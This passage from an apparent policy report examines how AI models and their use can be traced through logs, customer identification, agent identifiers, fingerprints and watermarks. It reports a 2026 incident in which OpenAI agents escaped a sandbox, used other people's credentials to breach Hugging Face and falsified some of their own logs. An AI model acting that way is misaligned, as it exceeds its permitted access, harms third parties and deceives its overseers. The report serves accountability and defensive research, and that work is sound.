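Hugging Face answered the action question mostly by itself, at least for its own systems. It was lucky to get the logs from the Modal customer's environment, and a smaller company without forensic specialists might have recovered far less.

Hugging Face had leads on who had custody of the model. One was the name of an OpenAI server, but an intruder can fake such a name or route an attack through someone else's machines. Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI knew of its own role. Investigators with legal powers could have demanded records from OpenAI and the outside service, and would probably have established custody eventually.

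The investigators could not have identified the prototype from outside. To recognise a model, an investigator needs a copy of it, or at least some of its output, for comparison, and no outsider had either for the prototype. Even a perfect recognition test might have identified GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, and the investigators might then have wrongly blamed it for most of the attack.

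### Would a duty to keep and compare records have helped?

A duty to keep records would have changed little for these two companies, which already had most of what they needed, but it would matter more where logs are sparse. After the breach, Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, recommended that organisations running agents log every command and web request in durable form, so that investigators can quickly reconstruct incidents with more than 10,000 events (*OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository*, 2026). The recommendation is not binding.

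A duty to compare records could have achieved more. For example, a law could let the victim of an attack by an unknown agent send a public body a list of identifiers, such as stolen credentials and suspicious accounts, and require every frontier developer to search its logs for them within 24 hours. If Hugging Face had sent its list on 16 July, OpenAI might have found the match on 17 July, three days earlier than it did. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, since the recorded attack ended on 13 July. But OpenAI was still running the hacking test on 19 July, so with an earlier match it could have stopped the test sooner, and the other services could have been warned earlier.

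A duty could have prevented the July breach only if it had applied in May. It could have required developers to check regularly which outside systems their agents had accessed and to tell the owners about any unauthorised access. Hugging Face would then have learned about the exposed tokens, and about OpenAI's agents, about six weeks before the attack. It is guesswork whether this would have prevented the breach, because a warning about a few tokens might have seemed minor.

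Both duties have drawbacks. Companies suffer many break-ins, so developers would spend time on searches that find nothing. A central list of stolen credentials would attract thieves, though the body could circulate hashes instead. A harder problem is that a developer that expects a match to bring lawsuits has little reason to search thoroughly, so someone independent would need to check its searches. In July, OpenAI found the evidence and came forward, but a law also has to work for a company that would rather not do so.

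No existing American law clearly required even OpenAI's disclosure. At a hearing on 10 August, an official in California's emergency office testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the one category of reportable incident that doesn't require actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether this incident met each of those conditions is open to argument. They object that officials often need the report to find out whether the conditions apply.

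A report to the state might not have helped Hugging Face anyway. The law, as published on CounselStack, lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention victims. It also exempts the reports from public records requests. OpenAI did talk to law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards, and those didn't trigger the California law either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI is now asking the state to strengthen the law.

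### A model that nobody had released

OpenAI had not released the prototype behind most of the attack and never intended to, so duties that begin with release would not have applied to it. California's transparency reports, for example, cover each released model. They would have described the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had stronger safeguards than the version OpenAI used in the test.

The internal-use risk summaries that large developers send to the state cover unreleased models, but they contain no logs and no list of outsiders whose accounts an agent has used.

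Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to cover the most capable non-public models, since developers are likely to use these first and may run them with fewer safeguards. They favour periodic reports, partly because a company may be tempted to rush its assessment if the report is due at release. A tracing duty could start when a developer first lets a frontier model run commands on a computer, whether or not that computer is supposed to have internet access. The developer would record the model's version, its lineage, who may run it and where its logs are. Developers produce many experimental versions of each model, so there could be many entries, but software could create most of them. The entries could stay confidential until an incident gave someone a reason to ask for them.

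## Tracing the use of served models

OpenAI's own staff had been running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so once the company matched the evidence, it knew who had been in charge of them. When a customer misuses a served model (one that stays on its developer's or a host's computers), the developer's records identify only an account. To link the account to a person, an investigator needs several kinds of record, each of which is weaker evidence than it seems.

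### From signing up to getting an answer

Customer identification means checking who a customer is before granting access, as banks must do. The check can range from confirming an e-mail address to inspecting a passport. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through the API. This proves that somebody presented a valid document at the time of verification, but not that the same person typed a request six months later, because people share accounts, sell them and have their passwords stolen.

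Payment records connect an account to a card or a bank, and are most useful for comparing accounts. If one card pays for 200 accounts in 200 names, a single operator probably controls them all, even if every name is false. But a customer who buys access through a reseller leaves only the reseller's card on file.

For each request, the developer can log the time, the account, the network address, the text of the request, the answer and the exact version of the model. A complete entry proves that the account received that answer from that model. It does not show what the customer did next or why they made the request, since a teacher of a security course may ask for the same password-stealing program as a thief.

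Misuse detection software scores requests individually or by looking for patterns across many accounts. A flag shows only that a request resembles known misuse, so someone still has to review it. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading American companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse have had mixed success. Detection is improving, but companies have to trade it off against easy access to their products.

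Access tiers can soften that trade-off. The developer keeps the ordinary model cautious and lets verified users, such as security teams, do more. Hugging Face needed something like this in July, when commercial models refused to process the material from the attack. The record of a tier proves that the developer approved a named organisation for a stated purpose, and an approved organisation has privileges to lose. But fraudsters want those privileges too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people most often exploited those routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

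### One request along the chain

Suppose a small company sells a coding assistant that runs on a frontier model rented from a cloud host. A user asks the assistant for a program that copies saved passwords from a web browser, saying it is a backup tool. The host's misuse filter flags the request but lets it through, and nobody reviews the alert. Two months later, police investigating a theft at a dental clinic find the program on a computer there. A comment in the code names the coding assistant.

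| Party | Identifiers it holds | What it doesn't know | Deletes its records after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding company | User's account, e-mail address, card and network address; its own conversation number | Which version of the model answered | 30 days |
| Cloud host | Coding company's account; its own request number, the time, the model version and the alert | Who the user is | One year |
| Developer | Model version and its test results; total traffic from the host | The request, the user and possibly the coding company | Not applicable |

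The police go to the coding company, which deleted the conversation a month ago. The host still has the alert, but it is linked to the coding company's account, which 20,000 users share. The developer can explain how the model behaves but has no record of the request.

Longer retention would not be enough by itself, because the two companies number their records differently and can match them only by time. If the coding company sends 40 requests a second and the two clocks may differ by five seconds in either direction, the alert could belong to any of

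40 × 10 = 400 requests.

A shared identifier would solve this. The coding company would attach a random number to each request, and the host would store that number with its own request number and include it in any alert. The coding company could then match the alert to one conversation and one account.

A second key could identify repeat offenders without naming them. The coding company would compute a code from each user's account number and a secret that only it knows, and send the code with each of that user's requests. The host or the developer could see that thirty alerts concern one user and ask the coding company to block that user. Only the coding company could turn the code back into a name, and the police would need legal authority to get the name. OpenAI and Anthropic already provide an optional field for such a code in their APIs. A binding rule could make the field compulsory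 and require hosts to pass the code on.

The retention rule has to cover every party, because the trail can be lost once any one of them deletes its records. In this case, six months would have been enough, and the coding company could still have deleted the text of the conversation after 30 days if it had kept the shared number and the account. Lawmakers could add a freeze that stops deletion once someone reports an incident, though it couldn't restore records already deleted. American law already lets the government require providers of electronic communication services to preserve existing records for 90 days, with one extension, but it is unclear how many AI companies that covers. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve forensic records, including weights and telemetry (automatically collected data about a system's operation), according to the office of Congressman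 Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors.

Even complete records trace use only to an account. If the thief paid with a stolen card and hid their network address, the police would have a false name and perhaps some habits to compare with other cases.

### Logs that reveal tampering

The coding company might be tempted to remove the embarrassing conversation before the police arrive. A tamper-evident log makes this harder by linking the entries. Each entry includes a hash of the one before:

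hash of entry 502 = H(contents of entry 502 + hash of entry 501)

H is a standard function whose output changes completely if even one letter of the input changes. If an employee edits entry 501, its hash no longer matches the one that went into entry 502. An auditor finds the mismatch by recomputing the hashes in order.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of such a log in Python. One component attaches to common training software and records when fine-tuning starts, how the model scores and which files it saves. Another sits in front of a running model and records hashes of each request and answer, the response time and, if the operator wants it, a short preview of the text. A command-line tool lets managers enter approvals and exceptions in the same log. A checking program replays the chain and reports the first mismatch.

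The researchers showed that their example components work together by using them to produce a sample log. They also worked through on paper how a full log would help investigate two invented cases, one involving the bank's mortgage chatbot and the other a hospital's note-writing assistant. They describe the extra work as modest because developers need to add only a few lines of code, but they report no measurements of running costs, no trial with auditors and no attempt to attack the log.

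An attack would probably have exposed a weakness in the simple version. Someone who controls the whole log can change entry 501 and recompute every later hash, or delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter but unbroken chain. The full design allows for digital signatures and registering hashes with an outside service. If the coding company had to send its latest hash to the cloud host every hour, it could secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries. The chain still would not show events that the company never recorded.

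The design also lets companies link their logs without exchanging them. A company publishes a signed pointer, which gives the location of a log entry and a few harmless details, such as the model version and a file's hash. An auditor at another company can confirm that the entry exists and matches these details without reading the confidential part. In the coding example, the host could return a signed pointer with every answer, giving the coding company proof of which version it had used.

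### Identifiers for AI agents

An agent may visit hundreds of websites whose owners have no contract with its operator. If it causes damage, the website's owner sees a network address and perhaps a browser name. An agent identifier would add a label identifying the agent and its operator.

Alan Chan and colleagues set out much of the idea in two papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give each running instance, such as one chat session, its own identifier, just as each aircraft has a registration as well as a model name. The identifier would link to information such as whom to contact to shut the instance down. Instance identifiers would have been useful in July, when investigators had to separate the actions of hundreds of agents running on two models.

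A label identifying an AI agent is of little use if any program can copy it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues therefore extend the login standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The user issues a signed credential that names the agent and limits what it may do. A shop could check the signature and learn that the agent may spend up to $100 on the user's behalf until Friday. The credential would later show who had authorised the purchase.

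The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards on how organisations can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time and revoke their access. Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) says that verification should rest on more than a vendor's word. The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions, and NIST would have a year to write them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

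The bill would bind federal agencies and put pressure on companies that want federal contracts, but most organisations could ignore its standards. The standards may still become common, because large software suppliers rarely want to maintain a separate product for the government. The bill's supporters include GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, and Infoblox, which manages the systems behind them. Infoblox welcomes the bill's use of the domain name system to find agents, which might bring both companies business.

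Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission and require agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

Identifiers work best when an honest operator's agent makes a mistake. If the Anthropic model that submitted 20 visa applications had carried one, the State Department could have seen immediately whom to contact. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's credentials and falsified some of their own logs, so they probably would not have presented a valid identifier. Websites could block unidentified agents, but an agent that operates an ordinary browser can look much like a person, and a strict website would also block some people.

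### Large-scale distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, severely tests these records because the customer wants millions of answers and has a strong reason to hide. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In February 2026 it said three Chinese developers had still obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

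A larger case followed. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as The Standard reported. The average per account was

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges a day.

An office worker could easily send that many. Checking accounts one at a time would miss such a customer, unless a few accounts sent most of the requests.

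Anthropic found the February campaigns by comparing accounts. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic used details attached to the requests to trace them to particular researchers at DeepSeek. In Moonshot's case, the details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

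Anthropic could name companies from its records, but by then millions of answers had already got out, partly because the developers bought access from proxy services. These services resell access through networks of accounts on Anthropic's own API and on other companies' clouds. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

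OpenAI described similar evasion to a House committee in February. According to The News, accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through outside routing services that hid the source. OpenAI's memo suggests that its attempts to block distillation had not ended it, the Taipei Times (2026) noted. An April White House memo, quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, also referred to tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

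On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The advisory says the extraction began in late 2024 at the latest. Moonshot alone allegedly used 18 models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

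According to the advisory, some requests went through cloud companies and resellers that strip out identifying details, and others through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If one route closed, the operators' systems automatically switched to another, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports. The shared key in the coding example would fail here, because it depends on every intermediary passing it on. A rule could forbid hosts and resellers from removing it, but a foreign grey-market reseller would have little reason to obey. The developer could still treat traffic without a key as suspect.

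The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately and for accounts that act in coordination. They also want developers, cloud providers and resellers to share what they find, since none of them sees a whole campaign. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory names nobody to organise the sharing and describes no legal protection for companies that take part.

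A more troubling recommendation is that developers secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers. They would do it secretly because a distiller who knows about the change will switch accounts. But an honest customer with unusually heavy use could also get worse answers and have no way to find out. Developers that do this should at least record it in the request log, because an investigator may otherwise blame the model for an error the developer introduced on purpose.

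Chinese officials have said more about distillation than about the accounts. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended it as a standard method of AI development. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

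The officials are right about the technique, and Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate. Distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing ones. US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale either, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June. But the officials' reply doesn't explain the thousands of accounts in false names. Anthropic, however, published totals and conclusions without the underlying logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. In their advisory, the agencies add their authority to the accusation, but they say only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" and offer no direct evidence of state direction. An independent body with access to the logs could settle who sent the requests, but whether the collection amounts to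 theft is a legal question.

### Privacy, cost and displacement

A rule that links chatbot conversations to users' passports could do serious harm if the records leaked. In 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a supplier may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content to a minimum, favoring data about a request over its text, and logging everyone who consults the records. Companies can also delete an identity document after checking it and keep only a confirmation. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, because even a record of when someone used a suicide-prevention assistant reveals private information.

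Businesses have a related objection, because law firms and hospitals often buy access under zero-retention contracts, which require the developer to delete each request once the model has answered it. In 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, but the order did not cover business customers with zero-retention agreements. As a compromise, the customer could keep the text while the developer keeps the time, the account, the model version and a hash of the exchange. If the customer later produced an altered text, it would not match the hash. The developer could still run its misuse filter before deleting the request, but it could not search old requests for a pattern that it discovers later, which is probably how it would find someone distilling the model slowly.

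Storage is the smallest cost for small firms. If the coding company logged a million requests a day at 500 bytes each, excluding the text, a year's records would take up about 180 gigabytes. Storing them at two cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $4 a month. Checking identities and answering official demands cost much more because they take staff time. A law could put most of the work on the cloud hosts, which are few and large, and require small firms only to attach the two keys and keep a list of their users. It could also limit strict identity checks to the riskiest capabilities, so that a recipe app, for example, would not have to check its users' passports.

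Displacement is harder to answer, because a user who doesn't want to be traced can move to a foreign service with looser rules or run an open-weight model on a rented computer. The strictest rules may therefore mainly record people who have nothing to hide. Still, open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so monitoring served models gives defenders a period when use of the newest capabilities is recorded. Some offenders will also remain on monitored services through convenience or carelessness, as the researchers whose request details gave them away apparently did. Once a model with the same capabilities can be downloaded, its users can avoid these records altogether.

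## Tracing models whose weights are public

When people run a model from downloaded weights, the developer doesn't get the account records and request logs that would help it trace use of a model on its own servers. Nobody knows how much use goes unrecorded. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. But OpenRouter's billing records don't cover models that companies run on their own hardware, as Uren points out in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), an account of a congressional report.

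After a model's weights are made public, an investigator can often still work out which model a file came from. But records of who held the file and how they used it exist only if those people chose to keep them.

### Gates and licences

A developer can require users to log in, give contact details and accept terms before they download a model, for example on Hugging Face. This produces a list of the first recipients but not of the people they gave copies to. Meta approved researchers one by one for access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum.

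Gated access works better if each recipient gets a slightly different, marked copy. When a Mistral model leaked in January 2024, the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer and said the leaked copy was watermarked. Marking each copy is practical for a release to fifty partners, but hardly for one with a million downloads.

Many models also have few licence terms to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, 61.4% used permissive open-source licences and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. A policy generally binds only users who agreed to it or had clear notice of it, and American courts are sceptical of terms that users can see only by following a link. Open-source licences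 rest on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all.

Licences could have helped trace models, since even permissive ones require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the original copyright notice. But in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that only 5.75% of applications built on models with complete notices had kept those notices.

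### Hashes and signatures

A file's hash identifies exact copies wherever they appear, with practically no false matches. If the developer signs the hash with a secret key, anyone can use the matching public key to check that the developer published that exact file. DoorDash, the delivery company, told congressional investigators that it checks model files against their hashes before using them.

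But a hash can't identify any derivative of a model, because fine-tuning, merging and compression (storing each weight less precisely to save memory) all change the weights.

Signatures can still help trace derivatives if the modifiers cooperate. Each modifier would sign a statement containing the hashes of the model it started from and the model it produced. An auditor could then follow these statements back to the original model. A modifier could sign a false statement, but the signature would then be evidence against that modifier.

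### Declared lineage

Most lineage records today are much simpler. Hugging Face has an optional field where uploaders can name a model's parent, but nobody verifies it. *TensorDex* (2026) counted 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found that 74.2% had no lineage information. Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent, but that can't explain most of the missing information. Even among the most downloaded fifth of repositories, 54.3% had no lineage information. Uploaders also copy the information from other models' pages, including any errors.

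In a survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40% of respondents who publish models and 45% of those who reuse them named undocumented parent models as an obstacle to tracing lineage. Both groups check a model's parent mostly by reading its description and judging the uploader's reputation. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) calls models of unknown origin "lost models".

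Where uploaders do fill in the field, the records are useful. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used them to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. The tree of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, contains 146 derivatives over five generations. If IBM found a dangerous flaw in the original, the tree would show which derivatives to check first, though it would omit any that nobody had declared.

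A parent's name also leaves out much of a model's ancestry, such as the datasets used to build it. *Model Maps* (2026) recorded these wider dependencies by hand for 15 model families, using the developers' technical reports. This took careful reading even for well-known models, and most small modifiers publish no such report.

### Fingerprints from weights

Investigators need other methods when nobody has declared a model's parent or they doubt the declaration. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which come from characteristics a model already has, from watermarks, which somebody deliberately adds. Fingerprints therefore also work on models that nobody prepared for tracing.

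Fine-tuning usually moves a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative stays recognisably close to its parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that compares weights sampled from the same positions in each model. The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. On its similarity scale, where 1 means identical, a compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original, and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

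The tool was tested on 15 published models, each compared with eight possible parents. It identified all 13 true pairs and gave no false positives among the other 107.

The tool can also take some merged models apart. If a modifier mixes 60% of model A with 40% of model B, each weight in the result is approximately

merged weight = 0.6 × A's weight + 0.4 × B's weight.

Ordinary statistics, applied to half a million sampled weights, can recover the proportions in which parent models were merged. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. The method works only if the candidates include the right parents, and it can't detect distillation, because a distilled model may learn another model's behaviour without inheriting any of its weights.

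Similarity doesn't show which of two models came first, which matters if each developer accuses the other of copying. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third member of the same family. Different fine-tuning runs tend to push a parent's weights in unrelated directions, so the directions from the parent to two of its children are at about a right angle, with a cosine near 0. From one child, the sibling lies partly in the same direction as the parent, so the angle between them is smaller. If the two runs moved the weights equally far, it is 45 degrees, with a cosine of about 0.71. Of the two disputed models, the one with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent. This rule was right for 95.3% of parent-child pairs in a collection of 176 models, judged by the lineage their uploaders declared.

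A 2025 dispute shows how hard such evidence can be to use. In July, an anonymous group alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured how much certain weights vary in each layer, and the two models' patterns had a correlation of 0.927. Unrelated models usually have a correlation between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the allegation, and the analysis then disappeared from the web. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun the analysis. They consider a false accusation the worst mistake a tool for tracing models can make, so theirs reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation".

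### Fingerprints from answers

If a company offers a suspected copy only through an app, an investigator can't inspect its weights but can ask it questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong in a consistent and unusual way. Unrelated models can share many correct answers, but models that share dozens of odd mistakes are probably related. In one example, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so for 10.

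Across 770 pairs of models, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Four older methods detected between 7% and 19%, partly because the researchers queried many original models and their suspected derivatives in different formats. When the researchers used one format throughout, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%.

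One of those older methods, from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), checks how often two models choose the same next word. It detected only 19% of related pairs in the Stemma test, but 91% in a test by Li and colleagues, with what works out to one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons. The detection rate clearly depends on which models the researchers choose and how they query them. So a law requiring 90% detection would mean little unless it also specified the test.

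Tracing a distilled model to its teacher requires separate methods. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for models that handle images as well as text. It checks whether the suspected teacher assigns unusually high probability to the student's answers, compared with the probabilities other models assign. The investigator needs questions similar to those used in the distillation, which may be hard to guess.

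*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) instead has the developer slightly bias its model's answers, so that a student model trained on them shows a detectable pattern. This suits models that the developer runs itself. When the weights are public, the distiller generates the answers on its own computers, so the developer can't add the bias.

### Watermarks

One way to watermark a model's weights is to make the model give a prearranged reply to a secret question. Another is to make it slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that only someone with the key can detect in its text. For an open-weight model, this preference has to be built into the weights, because users can leave out any separate software that adds it.

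Such marks tend to weaken as people modify the model. All detection rates below are at a 1% false-alarm rate. *MarkTune* (2025) reports 96.4% for the untouched model, 83.8% after removing some of the weights, 75.4% after compression and 58.4% after a merge. The watermark in *OpenMarkX* (2025) was detected 28% of the time after a merge, 43% after a short period of fine-tuning and 17% after a longer one, which was still better than the earlier watermarks in the same comparison. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on instructions, a mark can stay strong in general text but fade in answers to users' requests, which are probably the texts an investigator has.

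Watermarks seem to do little damage to a model's performance. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) found that test scores stayed within about two percentage points of the unmarked model's.

| Method | Exact copy | Fine-tuning | Compression | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash or signature | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Declared lineage | If the uploader keeps it | If the modifier declares it | If the modifier declares it | If the modifier names every parent | Rarely declared |
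| Fingerprint from weights | Yes | Usually | Usually | Often, if the parents are known | No |
| Fingerprint from answers | Yes | Usually | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Watermark in text | Yes | Fades | Mostly | Often lost | Only if the student learns it |

Most of these results come from ordinary modifications by people who weren't trying to hide anything. Determined users can weaken or remove some fingerprints and watermarks. Liu and colleagues also warn of forgery, which could make an unrelated model look like a copy. A developer that relied on a watermark alone might fail to recognize its own model, or might wrongly accuse someone else of copying it.

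### Searching a million models

The earlier example of false matches had 100 copies among 100,000 models. In a whole repository, true derivatives may be rarer still, so even a much better test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a repository hosts 1,000,000 models, and 200 of them derive from a model with a dangerous flaw. A test detects 99% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other models:

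200 × 0.99 = 198 correct flags

999,800 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false flags

198 ÷ 1,198 ≈ 17% of flags correct

Published scores can hide this problem, because researchers test on collections with a much higher share of true derivatives. In Li and colleagues' test of the next-word method, one pair in 16 was related, and over 99% of the flags were correct. With the same error rates, a search of the million models would produce about 183 correct flags and 417 false ones, so only 30% would be correct. At its 1% false-alarm setting, Stemma would produce about 10,000 false flags, and fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

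If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would confirm 196 of the 198 derivatives and only about one of the 1,000 false flags. More than 99% of the remaining flags would then be correct.

The two tests' errors are unlikely to be truly independent. Two unrelated models from one company may share an architecture and much of their training data, and both tests may wrongly identify them as related. The same error could occur with models distilled from the same teacher. If the second test repeated a tenth of the first test's false alarms, 100 would remain, and only 66% of the flags would be correct.

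The false-alarm rate is also hard to measure. The modelDNA test raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons, but its true rate could still be nearly 3%, which would mean almost 30,000 false alarms in a million models. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 comparisons of unrelated models without a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues say nobody should use Stemma's scores as the sole basis for enforcement. A flag could instead justify asking the modifier for its training records, or comparing release dates to rule out impossible parents. These checks are much more likely than another fingerprint to provide independent evidence.

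### How safety information gets lost

Tracing a model to its parent is less useful if the parent's safety information has been lost. Almost all of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues studied had a model card, but only 75.2% of the cards had safety-specific content. Much of that content was general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, with no explanation of what had been tested. More popular models did not have better safety documentation.

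A model's safety information may get lost as people modify and repost the model, a problem Chae and colleagues call "documentation decay". Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives' cards contain phrases showing that software wrote them. The licence also changes in about 15% of parent-child links, usually to looser terms, which sometimes breaks the parent's licence.

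Fine-tuning can make the original model card false, so a modifier that copies the card in full would also have to repeat the safety tests, or at least say that it hasn't. For example, a card that truthfully says the original model refuses to help with weapons would mislead users of a modified version that no longer refuses.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that lists a model's ancestors, including models whose outputs helped train it, and the failures testers observed. They suggest that future cards be signed and that software automatically pass the ancestry information on to derivatives. They acknowledge that developers would still be reporting on themselves, and suggest outside audits and checks by repositories.

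### Where the law could place duties

#### At first release

It is simplest to impose duties at the original release, because frontier developers are few and easy to find. A law could require the developer to sign its files, publish a safety card, and deposit the model's hash and fingerprint with a public body. A modelDNA fingerprint is only about 1.5 megabytes. The public body could then use its own copy of the evidence to settle a dispute like the one over Pangu. The law could also require a watermark, though the test results suggest that many derivatives would lose it.

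These duties would help people recognise derivatives but wouldn't show who is using them. The duties also depend on the developer's country adopting them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes to attract developers with a trade. American companies would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security if they committed to regular open-weight releases, each after an independent risk evaluation.

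#### On repositories and hosts

*California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* prohibits repositories, from 1 January 2027, from knowingly offering a generative AI system that fails to place the required disclosures in its output. The law covers any website or application that lets Californians download a system's weights or source code, even for free (Mayer Brown, 2025). But the disclosures concern images, video and audio, so the rule does little for language models. It also doesn't require a record of which model a system came from.

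A similar law could require every uploader to name the models theirs was derived from or declare that there are none. The repository would keep the uploader's details, block exact copies of withdrawn files by their hashes, and compare popular uploads with the deposited fingerprints. At two minutes per model, checking all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would take one computer about 11 years, or 100 computers about 40 days. Handling false matches would take much more work, and uploaders would need a way to contest them before the repository removed anything.

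Cloud hosts could restore more of the missing records, because many companies run open-weight models on rented computers. When a cloud company offers a model as a service, it could log the model file's hash with the customer's account, as it might for a closed model. If a customer rents a bare machine and installs the model privately, the host can't easily log the hash without inspecting what customers run, which many businesses would refuse to accept.

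People who modify a model can avoid rules on repositories by using a foreign repository or sharing files directly, and such rules don't reach models kept on private hardware. They would still cover most ordinary modifiers, who want other people to find their work.

#### A limit on publication

The strictest option would forbid developers to publish the weights of models above a certain capability level. Unlike the other duties, it would take effect before developers lose control of the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. American export law generally does not cover published technology, so a ban would probably need separate legal authority.

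The limit would have to be based on tests, including tests of how easily someone could remove the safeguards, rather than on training computation. It would also have to account for what others have already published, because forbidding an American model prevents little harm if a foreign one with the same capability is available to everyone. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) examines whether governments could implement a ban and what it would mean for countries that want to control their own AI.

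A limit would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

### The dispute over open release

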